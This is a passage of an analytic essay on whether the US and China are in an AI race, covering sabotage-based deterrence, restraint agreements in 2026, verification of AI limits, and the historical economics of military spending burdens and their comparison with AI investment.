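A state that fears losing could also try to stop its rival from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will sabotage any rival that seems close to building superintelligence alone. They might begin with cyberattacks on its data centres and go as far as missile strikes. If every government expects sabotage, none will try to win outright. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it roughly describes the situation today, and that governments should make it more stable.

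In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that the threat of sabotage will slow AI down, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. This figure is the product of three estimates. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then be willing to carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, and the three claims are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

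Much of the criticism concerns the lack of a clear line that a rival must not cross. The United States could add computing power gradually without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know which flight into NATO airspace would lead an ally to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

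Sabotage might also fail, because the leader could move its training into fortified underground sites or spread it across many places. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there.

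If the threat of sabotage works, a state that is behind does not have to race, and one that is ahead gains little by racing. Racing would invite an attack on the leader, as an unfinished nuclear programme does. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because Russia has no other way to compete. Sabotage is an option only for states with strong cyber forces or missiles, and preferably with nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation, so Brazil could not use it.

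Making this kind of deterrence more reliable would require some odd policies. Delaney suggests that governments that favour it should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing. Weaker cybersecurity would probably be hard to defend to voters, because the government would be deliberately leaving its most valuable computers open to Chinese hackers.

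The leading country could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it might far outweigh any damage to America's reputation, and a later president might not want to keep it. However, rivals would need less reassurance if they doubted that AI could bring that much power. A promise that made an American attack seem somewhat less likely might then be enough to keep them from starting a war.

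### The case that a race is under way

American officials say openly that they are racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the American commitment to winning for granted and think the United States should go as fast as possible.

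Spending and trade policy partly fit these statements. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and American companies are investing far more. The US government also restricts China's access to advanced chips. In China, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

American policy is less consistent than the speeches, though. The government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence, which is strange if the winner of the race is expected to keep its lead permanently. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy in the AI competition than in the nuclear arms race.

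Another puzzle is that Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a confident leader will be the one to pause. But in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead but was not "putting on brakes". He may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or he may want the largest possible lead. Almost all independent estimates of the gap are also shorter than a year.

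### The case that it is something else

Countries in an arms race usually spend heavily on the weapons they are racing to build. But Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. The share depends on what counts as AI, and the 1.8 billion dollars requested for 2024 was nearer 0.2 per cent of a budget of over 800 billion. Both figures predate the 2026 war on Iran, in which AI helped to choose targets, so the share may have grown since.

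Scharre prefers to call it an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use AI best. His earlier essay, CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), points out that being slow to adopt a general-purpose technology can be very costly. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. So Scharre denies that there is an arms race, but not that falling behind would hurt. He does worry about a race in speed, in which each side gives machines more control over combat because the other side's machines react faster than people can.

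The defence budget is also a poor measure of frontier AI development, because private companies fund most of that work. These companies certainly race each other, and would do so even if China did not exist.

China's government seems to care more about using AI than about building superintelligence first. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to get AI into industry, boost the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has also not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort to reach superintelligence would probably require.

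This evidence is limited, because governments do not publish everything they plan, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. China may also be focusing on adoption because it is short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that a strategy based on adoption suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data but less computing power. With more chips, Beijing might choose differently. And if Jeffrey Ding is right that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies, China is competing seriously, but for a different goal from the one Washington has in mind.

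American companies helped to spread the idea of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues studied this, and one of them summarised the study in the Transformer article. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

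A company can profit from a claim that is true, so none of this shows that the race is imaginary. But companies use the same race to justify opposite policies, so appealing to it does little to settle which policy is right. Anthropic has cited competition with China as a reason to block chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Describing the two countries as racing can also lead them to race. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the American plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Richardson's terms, talk of a race raises k, because each side reacts more strongly to what the other does.

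On balance, American companies are racing each other, Chinese companies are trying to catch up, and both governments want their country to be ahead. But Beijing does not act as though the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, and Washington only sometimes does.

### Moves towards restraint in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI when they met in Washington in September, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent added that they would keep competing for supremacy.

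After the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit Trump also rejected any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

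These steps require little of either side, since a hotline does not limit what anyone builds. They could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, and in a stag hunt even such limited contact can build some of the trust a larger agreement would need.

The companies have gone further. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays show that leading companies can stop for a few weeks without losing their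 place. A government would have to believe much more than that before it stopped for years.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

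Three weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement will do little to slow any race between the two countries.

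### What an inspector could check

OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

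Other promises would be even harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a warning about an incident arrived, but not that a laboratory never hid an incident. A general who promises to keep a human in charge of a weapon could change its software within minutes during a war.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that verification is "almost impossible" with a hostile government. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count will have changed. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while the United States obeys its own laws, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's of later treaties. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper on verification.)

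Their alternative weakens this case somewhat. They want the United States to deny China chips and the machines that make them, and think such controls could work for five to ten years. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could probably count the ones in a declared data centre. Undeclared data centres would be a bigger problem. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

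Limits on large, visible equipment have partly worked before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. The treaty halted an expensive race, but the navies then competed in cruisers, and Japan had left the treaty system by the end of 1936. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as shipyards, but the software they run is much easier to hide, so an agreement limiting data centres would probably shift the competition to software.

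Inspections could also encourage risk-taking. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a country was keeping to its limits without revealing how capable its AI systems were.

Even an accurate count of a country's chips would become a worse measure of its AI capability each year. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that AI software is improving fast enough to double the value of a given chip every six months. If that pace continued, a country that added no chips for three years would end up with the equivalent of 64 times its original computing power. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap on chips or also limit research on algorithms,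 which is much harder to inspect.

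## How much states give up for military strength

The fifth step of the argument is that technological competitiveness takes priority over living standards. Governments have long faced a similar choice between military strength and living standards. Economists call the share of national income that a state spends on its military the military burden. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reports a median burden of 1.91 per cent in records for 161 countries. A few states have spent at least ten times that share.

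### A contest between two equal states

In the late 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer devised a model that produces a number for the burden. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, derive it step by step. Two states each have resources R. Each spends some of them, G, on arms and uses the rest to produce goods. Nobody enforces property rights, so the two states' arms decide how they divide everything they produce. The first state's share is

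p = G₁^r ÷ (G₁^r + G₂^r)

where r measures how decisive an edge in arms is. The first state ends up with p × (2R − G₁ − G₂). Buying another unit of arms increases its share but leaves fewer goods to divide, so it should keep arming until the gain equals the loss:

(increase in p from one more unit) × (2R − G₁ − G₂) = p

Because the states are identical, they choose the same G, and each gets half. One more unit of arms then raises a state's share by r ÷ 4G, so the condition becomes

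(r ÷ 4G) × 2(R − G) = ½

which gives G = R × r ÷ (1 + r). The burden is therefore r ÷ (1 + r).

| r | Share of the goods for a state with twice its rival's arms | Burden when the states are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 5% |

Suppose r is 1 and each state has 100 units. If both spent 20 on arms, each would consume 80. But a state that raised its spending to 30 would get 60 per cent of the 150 units the two had left, which is 90. Its rival would respond by spending more too, and they would end up spending 50 and consuming 50 each.

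The sacrifice thus depends on r, which measures how much a state can win with an edge in arms. A secure nuclear deterrent should reduce the sacrifice, and a technology likely to bring victory should increase it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate r from real conflicts.

The model also assumes that everything both states produce is at stake, which is rarely true. If only a tenth of it were at stake and each state kept the rest of its own output, the burden at r = 1 would be 5 per cent instead of 50. A low burden can therefore mean either that arms have little effect on the outcome or that little is at stake.

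When two states have unequal resources, the poorer one spends a larger share of them on arms. If one has 150 units, the other has 50 and r is 0.25, both spend 20 on arms. That is 13 per cent of the richer state's resources and 40 per cent of the poorer one's, and both end up consuming 80. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer state spends a larger share because it has less production to give up and more to gain from its rival's output. The result does not hold under every assumption about production, but it suggests that a poor state with a rich enemy will face the most pressure.

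In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if r, the decisiveness of arms, is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

Arms are only part of the cost of such a contest. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that conflict in general costs economies considerably more than the inefficiencies economists usually measure.

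### What changes when states expect to meet again

States choose only once in Hirshleifer's model, but in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) two states repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Under certain conditions neither ever attacks, and one of the possible peaceful outcomes is the best for both. Powell concluded that anarchy explains little, if anything, that is distinctive about international politics, which is a problem for an argument that starts from anarchy.

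Fearon (2018) adds in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arms help a state get its way in disputes short of war. Two states can agree to limit their arms, but only down to the level at which one of them would gain by suddenly building up and attacking. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

A much simplified version of the model shows how quickly the limit can rise. Two equal states each have an income of 1 a year and spend a share, a, on arms. One of them secretly puts its whole income into arms for a year and then attacks. Its chance of winning is v ÷ (v + a), where v is what a unit of arms is worth in attack compared with defence. Suppose the winner gets 1.3 a year from then on, after allowing for war damage, and needs no more arms, while the loser gets nothing. If both states care so much about the future that one year's sacrifice hardly matters, peace lasts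 as long as

1 − a ≥ 1.3 × v ÷ (v + a)

| v | Lowest burden that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 30% |
| 0.4 | None |

Arms make an attack less likely to succeed, but they also leave a state with less to consume in peacetime, and so less to lose by going to war. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which is why the burden rises faster and faster. In this example, no amount of arms is enough to deter an attack once v passes about 0.35.

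In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model to cover wars as well as peace. They find that states are best off when defence is much easier than attack, and worst off when the balance is in the middle, where they spend heavily on deterrence and any war is long and destructive. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but short, and the winner can stop paying for arms. The state of Qin, for example, conquered the rest of China in nine years. They add that leaders often expect quick victories that do not come, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

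This complicates the fifth step. A new weapon that made conquest somewhat easier could justify a large sacrifice. But if it made conquest easy enough, even a very large sacrifice would not keep a state safe.

### The Soviet Union and the United States

The Soviet Union is the usual example of a country that armed at its people's expense, but nobody knows exactly how much it spent. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compared differing estimates for 1980. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported a similar range in 1989.

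| Who made the estimate | Year it covers | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government, at the time | 1980 | 2.8% |
| Soviet government, revised in 1989 | 1980 | 7.9% |
| CIA | 1980 | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 1980 | 17.3% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 1989 | 9% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group | 1989 | 23–25% |

The official budget was so low because the government recorded weapons purchases and military research under civilian headings. The CIA instead estimated the numbers of Soviet tanks, missiles and soldiers and multiplied them by estimated prices. Its critics thought it missed improvements in the weapons and underestimated their cost. A document dated January 1981 suggests that even the high estimates were too low, but Harrison could not be sure it was genuine.

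In the 1980s the CIA estimated that military spending took about 14 per cent of national output in the Soviet Union and 7 per cent in the United States. It also estimated that the Soviet forces of 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, compared with American spending of $204 billion. The Soviet Union was paying for forces of roughly the same size out of a much smaller economy, as the paradox of power would suggest.

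But arms explain only a small part of the difference in living standards. In the 1970s the average Soviet citizen consumed about a third as much as the average American. If the Soviet Union had cut its military spending from 15 per cent of output to the American 7 and given all the savings to households, their consumption would have risen by roughly 15 per cent, to less than two-fifths of the American level. Most of the rest of the gap existed because the Soviet economy produced much less per worker and invested a large share of its output.

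Harrison also doubts that military spending brought down the Soviet economy. If a government pays for arms by reducing consumption, people are permanently poorer than they would have been, but their incomes can keep growing at the old rate. If it reduces investment instead, growth should slow only for a time. The Soviet economy may have been less adaptable than this reasoning assumes. But it began to collapse in 1990 even though Gorbachev had cut military spending in the late 1980s to free resources for investment and consumption.

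Soviet citizens could not vote against the burden of military spending, and for a long time their leaders hardly tried to reduce it. The CIA paper *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* concluded that Soviet leaders had not acted as though cost were a major factor in their military decisions. When Gorbachev did cut back, no other country attacked. The Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons, which presumably made the cuts less risky.

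In April 1950 American officials drafted a plan that envisaged military spending of perhaps 20 per cent of national income, which Congress seemed very unlikely to approve. Two months later North Korea invaded the South, and the military share rose from 5 per cent in 1950 to a Cold War peak of 13.2 per cent in 1953. Over the same years the private sector's share fell from 86.5 to 77.7 per cent, while the share for civilian government rose slightly.

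Households and companies therefore paid for the build-up. Because the economy grew by nearly a fifth in those three years, private spending still rose slightly in absolute terms, but by much less than it could have. After the Korean War the military share gradually declined, with interruptions for Vietnam and for the build-up under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The rivalry with Moscow lasted throughout, so it cannot alone have determined how much Americans had to spend on the military.

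Burdens near the top of Hirshleifer's table occur mainly in wars for survival or conquest. The United States spent more than 40 per cent of its income on defence in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Ukraine spent about a third of its income on its armed forces in 2024, and could do so partly because foreign governments helped pay for its pensions and schools.

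### Poor countries that built the bomb

Spending 5 per cent of national income on the military is much harder for a poor country than for a rich one. Suppose the average income is $1,500 a year and people need $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, to survive. That leaves $405, and military spending of $75 per person takes almost a fifth of it. Our World in Data describes estimates that compare military spending with this surplus income, and they show much higher burdens for poor states than the usual figures do.

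North Korea probably spends a larger share of its income on its military than any other country in peacetime. *North Korea's Weapon Production Location... Jagang Province Area is Key* (Yang) reports a US State Department estimate of 13.4 to 23.4 per cent of national income between 2007 and 2017. Even so, the North spent only about a tenth as much as South Korea in absolute terms. The range is wide because North Korean prices can be converted into dollars in several ways, as Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP* explains.

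Other estimates of North Korea's military spending disagree even more. An entry from the CIA's World Factbook, preserved by PRIA Technologies, gives 20 to 30 per cent for 2010 to 2020, or between $7 billion and $11 billion a year. The defence analysts Grevatt and MacDonald (2024) put the whole defence budget for 2023 at about $1.47 billion. The North Korean government says only that it spends 15.9 per cent of its budget on defence, which is a share of state spending, not national income.

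Nuclear weapons account for little of North Korea's military spending. K1 Project's *North Korea* puts nuclear spending at $0.5 billion in 2011 and total defence spending at $6.0 billion, or 15 per cent of national income. If those figures are roughly right and comparable, the nuclear programme cost a little over 1 per cent of national income. Most of the money must have gone on the rest of the armed forces, which have about a million soldiers.

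The bomb also cost North Korea export revenue, a loss that does not appear in any defence budget. The United Nations tightened its sanctions after the nuclear and missile tests of 2016 and 2017, and North Korea's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018. That drop was several times the estimated annual cost of the weapons.

North Korea was already poor long before its first nuclear test. The famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, followed the end of Soviet aid, severe floods and decades of bad farm policy. A different government could have spent less on the army and more on importing food, but ordinary North Koreans had no way to demand this.

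In 1965 **Pakistan's** foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, made the most famous statement of the fifth step when he said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass, or even go hungry, to get one of their own. He started the nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after India helped East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme did not require extreme hardship from its people. The economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in the 1980s, while the programme was making some of its most important progress. No reliable public figure exists for the cost of the bomb, but Pakistan bought or copied much of the technology, which was cheaper than inventing it. The armed forces took about 6 per cent of national income in that decade, mostly for soldiers and conventional weapons.

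Pakistan's nuclear programme, like North Korea's, provoked an expensive reaction abroad. The United States cut off most aid in 1990 because of it. After the 1998 tests, new sanctions brought Pakistan close to default, and the government froze people's foreign-currency bank accounts. Pakistan also neglected its schools, and in 1998 fewer than half of its people could read. But successive governments collected very little tax and rich landowners had little interest in paying more, and abandoning the bomb would not have changed either.

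Bangladesh is a rough comparison for Pakistan. It never sought nuclear weapons, spent a much smaller share of its income on its army, and eventually overtook Pakistan in income per person. However, it also had a booming clothing industry and no territorial dispute with India like the one over Kashmir.

Bhutto's party had won most of West Pakistan's seats in the 1970 election, so voters there had some say at the start. But the army overthrew Bhutto in 1977, and generals ruled for most of the following decade. The bomb was popular, so it is hard to say whether Pakistanis would have refused to pay for it if asked.

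China continued its bomb programme through the worst famine in recorded history, in which tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. Mao Zedong's government had started the programme in 1955, and it tested its first bomb in October 1964. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated the cost up to that test at 10.7 billion yuan, or about $4 billion at the time. Spread over ten years, this was around 1 per cent of national income a year.

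That was a lot for a country where people were starving, but the bomb did not cause the famine. Mao's Great Leap Forward forced peasants into communes and moved many of them from the fields to backyard steel furnaces. Officials exaggerated the harvests, and the state then took too much grain. In 1959 it exported more than 4 million tonnes. When the government changed course in 1961, it imported over 5 million tonnes without giving up the bomb. It could have fed many more people earlier if it had admitted what was happening.

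In the summer of 1961, China's leaders discussed whether to suspend the nuclear weapons programme to save money. The people who were going hungry took no part in the discussion. Some leaders wanted to do so, but Chen Yi, the foreign minister, replied that China should have the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers for it.

China had some reason for fear. The United States hinted at using nuclear weapons against it in 1955, and the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear experts in 1960. But the Chinese government's own policies were causing mass starvation, so China is a poor example of foreign competition forcing hardship on a country.

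### Britain and France

Rich countries can maintain small nuclear forces cheaply. In 2023, the British government planned to spend about £118 billion over ten years on its nuclear forces, including nuclear-powered submarines that carry no nuclear weapons. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of national income. France spends around 0.2 per cent, and spent about 1 per cent at the peak in the 1960s, when it was first building its force.

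Unlike Pakistan, both countries had rich economies and their own nuclear scientists, and Britain could buy American missiles. Neither has tried to match the American or Russian arsenals. A government that only wants to deter an attack can stop building weapons much earlier than one that wants to match its rivals' arsenals.

Nuclear weapons may even have saved Britain money. In 1957 the government decided to rely more on nuclear deterrence, cut the army and end conscription. Military spending fell from about 10 per cent of national income in the early 1950s to about 7 per cent in 1960. Hirshleifer's model would predict this fall if a deterrent makes conventional arms less decisive. But the Korean War had also ended, and Britain was giving up its colonies, so nuclear weapons can't account for the whole fall.

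British voters also had a chance to reject the country's nuclear weapons in 1983, when the Labour Party promised to get rid of them and lost the election badly. Its nuclear policy was only one reason for the defeat, but the result makes it hard to argue that the government imposed the cost of the weapons on an unwilling public.

### Whether arms displace social spending

In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) studied 114 large increases in military spending in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. They found little evidence that governments made the trade-off suggested by the phrase "guns or butter" and cut social spending, such as health care, during military build-ups. Governments usually spent more on both, and taxes stayed higher for 15 years or more. They paid for wars mainly with debt and for peacetime build-ups with a more even mix of debt and taxes.

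Studies of the United States reach similar conclusions, with exceptions. *Guns Versus Butter* (Mintz, 1989) found no general trade-off between defence and welfare spending from 1947 to 1980, in line with earlier studies, but did find specific trade-offs in the Reagan years. *Guns, Butter, and Growth* (Carter, Ondercin and Palmer, 2020) studied the period from 1947 to 2007 and concluded that whether there is a trade-off depends on the leaders. A president who wants to keep taxes low and avoid borrowing has to cut some spending, while one who wants to protect social programmes can borrow or raise taxes.

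Military spending still has a cost under these findings. A family that pays higher taxes has less to spend even if its pension is safe. Social spending might also have grown faster without the build-up, which a study of cuts can miss. In the United States from 1948 to 1989, when the military's share of national income rose by one percentage point, the private sector's share fell by about one point, so households and companies bore the cost and civilian government generally did not.

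The findings also do not apply easily to a country like Pakistan. A government that cannot borrow has to pay for a build-up at once, rather than spreading the cost over decades as a government that lenders trust can. It may have little to cut besides spending on schools and clinics.

Governments have usually had several ways to pay for military strength. Competition may lead a government to spend more on its army, but it doesn't determine whether the money comes from pensioners, high earners or future taxpayers.

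### How much safety the money buys

Heavy military spending would be easier to defend if it made a country much safer. Benmelech and Monteiro compared military spending with armed conflicts over 75 years. They found that ten years after a 12 per cent increase in spending, the average size of a yearly change in their data, the likelihood of conflict was 2 per cent lower than its average. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, so this is a fall from about 26 to 25.5 per cent.

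The increase in military spending did not seem to provoke conflict in the first few years, contrary to what people who worry about arms races might expect. But it made wars deadlier, raising battle deaths by 1.8 per cent a year while reducing the country's own losses by 3.4 per cent. The higher death toll appears to discourage fighting only slightly. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that conflicts tend to persist once they have begun, however deadly they are.

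The same increase reduced the risk of conflict by 3.6 per cent in democracies, but in autocracies it was followed by a rise of 0.84 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that autocracies more often arm to attack.

However, most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars, and the fall in risk came from those. Spending had no clear effect on a country's overall risk of war with other states. Benmelech and Monteiro then looked at pairs of countries. When the two together spent 11 per cent more, the probability of conflict between them was 5.3 per cent lower ten years later, if supporting each other's enemies counted as conflict. They found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries.

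The true effect may be larger, because governments often arm when they expect trouble, which makes arms look less useful than they are. An average over 161 countries is also a poor guide to the few that face a likely invasion. Estonia may get far more safety from its next billion euros of military spending than Portugal does. The study measures the effect of spending somewhat more, not of having no army.

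Even with these reservations, the finding weakens the claim that governments must keep increasing their efforts. For the median country, a 12 per cent increase costs about 0.2 per cent of national income a year. Both the cost and the benefit are modest, so a government could reasonably choose to make the increase or not.

### Europe's rearmament

European governments have been raising military spending since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's return to office. In 2025 they raised it by 14 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent in Asia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom*. In June 2025 NATO's members set a target of spending 3.5 per cent of national income on core defence by 2035, plus 1.5 per cent on related areas such as roads, ports and cybersecurity.

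The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) describes the build-up as among the largest in Western industrialised countries in 150 years. It is still small compared with most of the historical burdens. A country that raises military spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of its income gives up an extra 1.5 per cent, roughly equal to a year of European economic growth or a little more. If households bore the whole cost, they would reach any given standard of living a year or two later.

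Military build-ups are still hard to pay for. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many leaders have shown no interest in cutting popular domestic programmes, even though government debt worldwide is close to 100 per cent of annual output. Marzian and Trebesch (2025), in *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?*, found that past governments rarely paid for build-ups by cutting other spending, and that the larger the build-up, the more they borrowed. If Europe follows this pattern, it will pay most of the cost later through higher taxes.

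Germany has gone furthest in borrowing to pay for defence. In March 2025 its parliament changed the constitution so that most defence spending no longer counts towards the strict limit on government debt. Germany's economy is growing slowly, and its ageing population is making the welfare state more expensive. Funcas' *Germany's Rearmament Dilemma* (2026) says the question is now whether Germany can pay for rearmament while keeping its public finances and social model sound. The government has agreed a package of tax, pension and health reforms. The ageing population would have required some of these changes even without a threat from Russia, so not all of them are a cost of defence.

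Other governments have made more visible cuts. In 2025 Britain decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to help pay for defence. Many of the people this harms cannot vote in British elections. Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024 so that people would work an extra day and pay more tax. The French prime minister, François Bayrou, proposed abolishing two holidays as part of a plan to reduce the deficit, and lost office in September 2025 after parliament rejected his budget plans.

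Spain openly refused the new target. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said in June 2025 that the country could meet its military obligations by spending 2.1 per cent of national income and that spending 5 per cent would be incompatible with its welfare state. Trump threatened Spain with tariffs. Poland, which borders both Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, spent about 4.5 per cent that year. Spain can spend less partly because Poland and other allies stand between it and the Russian army.

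## Whether competing in AI lowers living standards

Unlike Poland's tanks, AI has civilian uses, so competing in it may lower living standards less than competing in arms does, and could even raise them. But AI could also harm people in a way that tanks don't, if governments no longer need their citizens' work and stop sharing wealth with them.

### How much income AI takes

The research firm TS Lombard estimated that the United States would put about 2 per cent of its national income into AI and data centres in 2026, according to Forbes' *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the share it spent on defence in 2025, and five times the share it spent on the Apollo moon programme at its peak. No other large economy spends nearly as large a share. China spends about 0.4 per cent of its income on data centres, a smaller share than Malaysia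 or Sweden, and the euro area spends about 0.2 per cent on AI.

Other estimates for the United States are higher, mostly because they cover different things. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) gets 3.5 per cent by adding up data centres, computers and all software, much of which has little to do with AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to reach nearly 4 per cent by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates an average of 3.6 per cent a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the country spent on its railways or motorways. That estimate assumes that companies finish a very large number of planned data centres.

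American households consume a little over two-thirds of national income. If they had given up the whole 2 per cent, their consumption would be about 3 per cent lower, but most of the money seems to have come from elsewhere. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that investment in data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, while total productive investment by companies stayed flat as a share of national income. Spending on many things unrelated to technology fell, though tariffs or high interest rates, rather than AI, may explain some of that fall. Households may still bear part of the cost later, because they won't earn wages from factories that companies didn't build.

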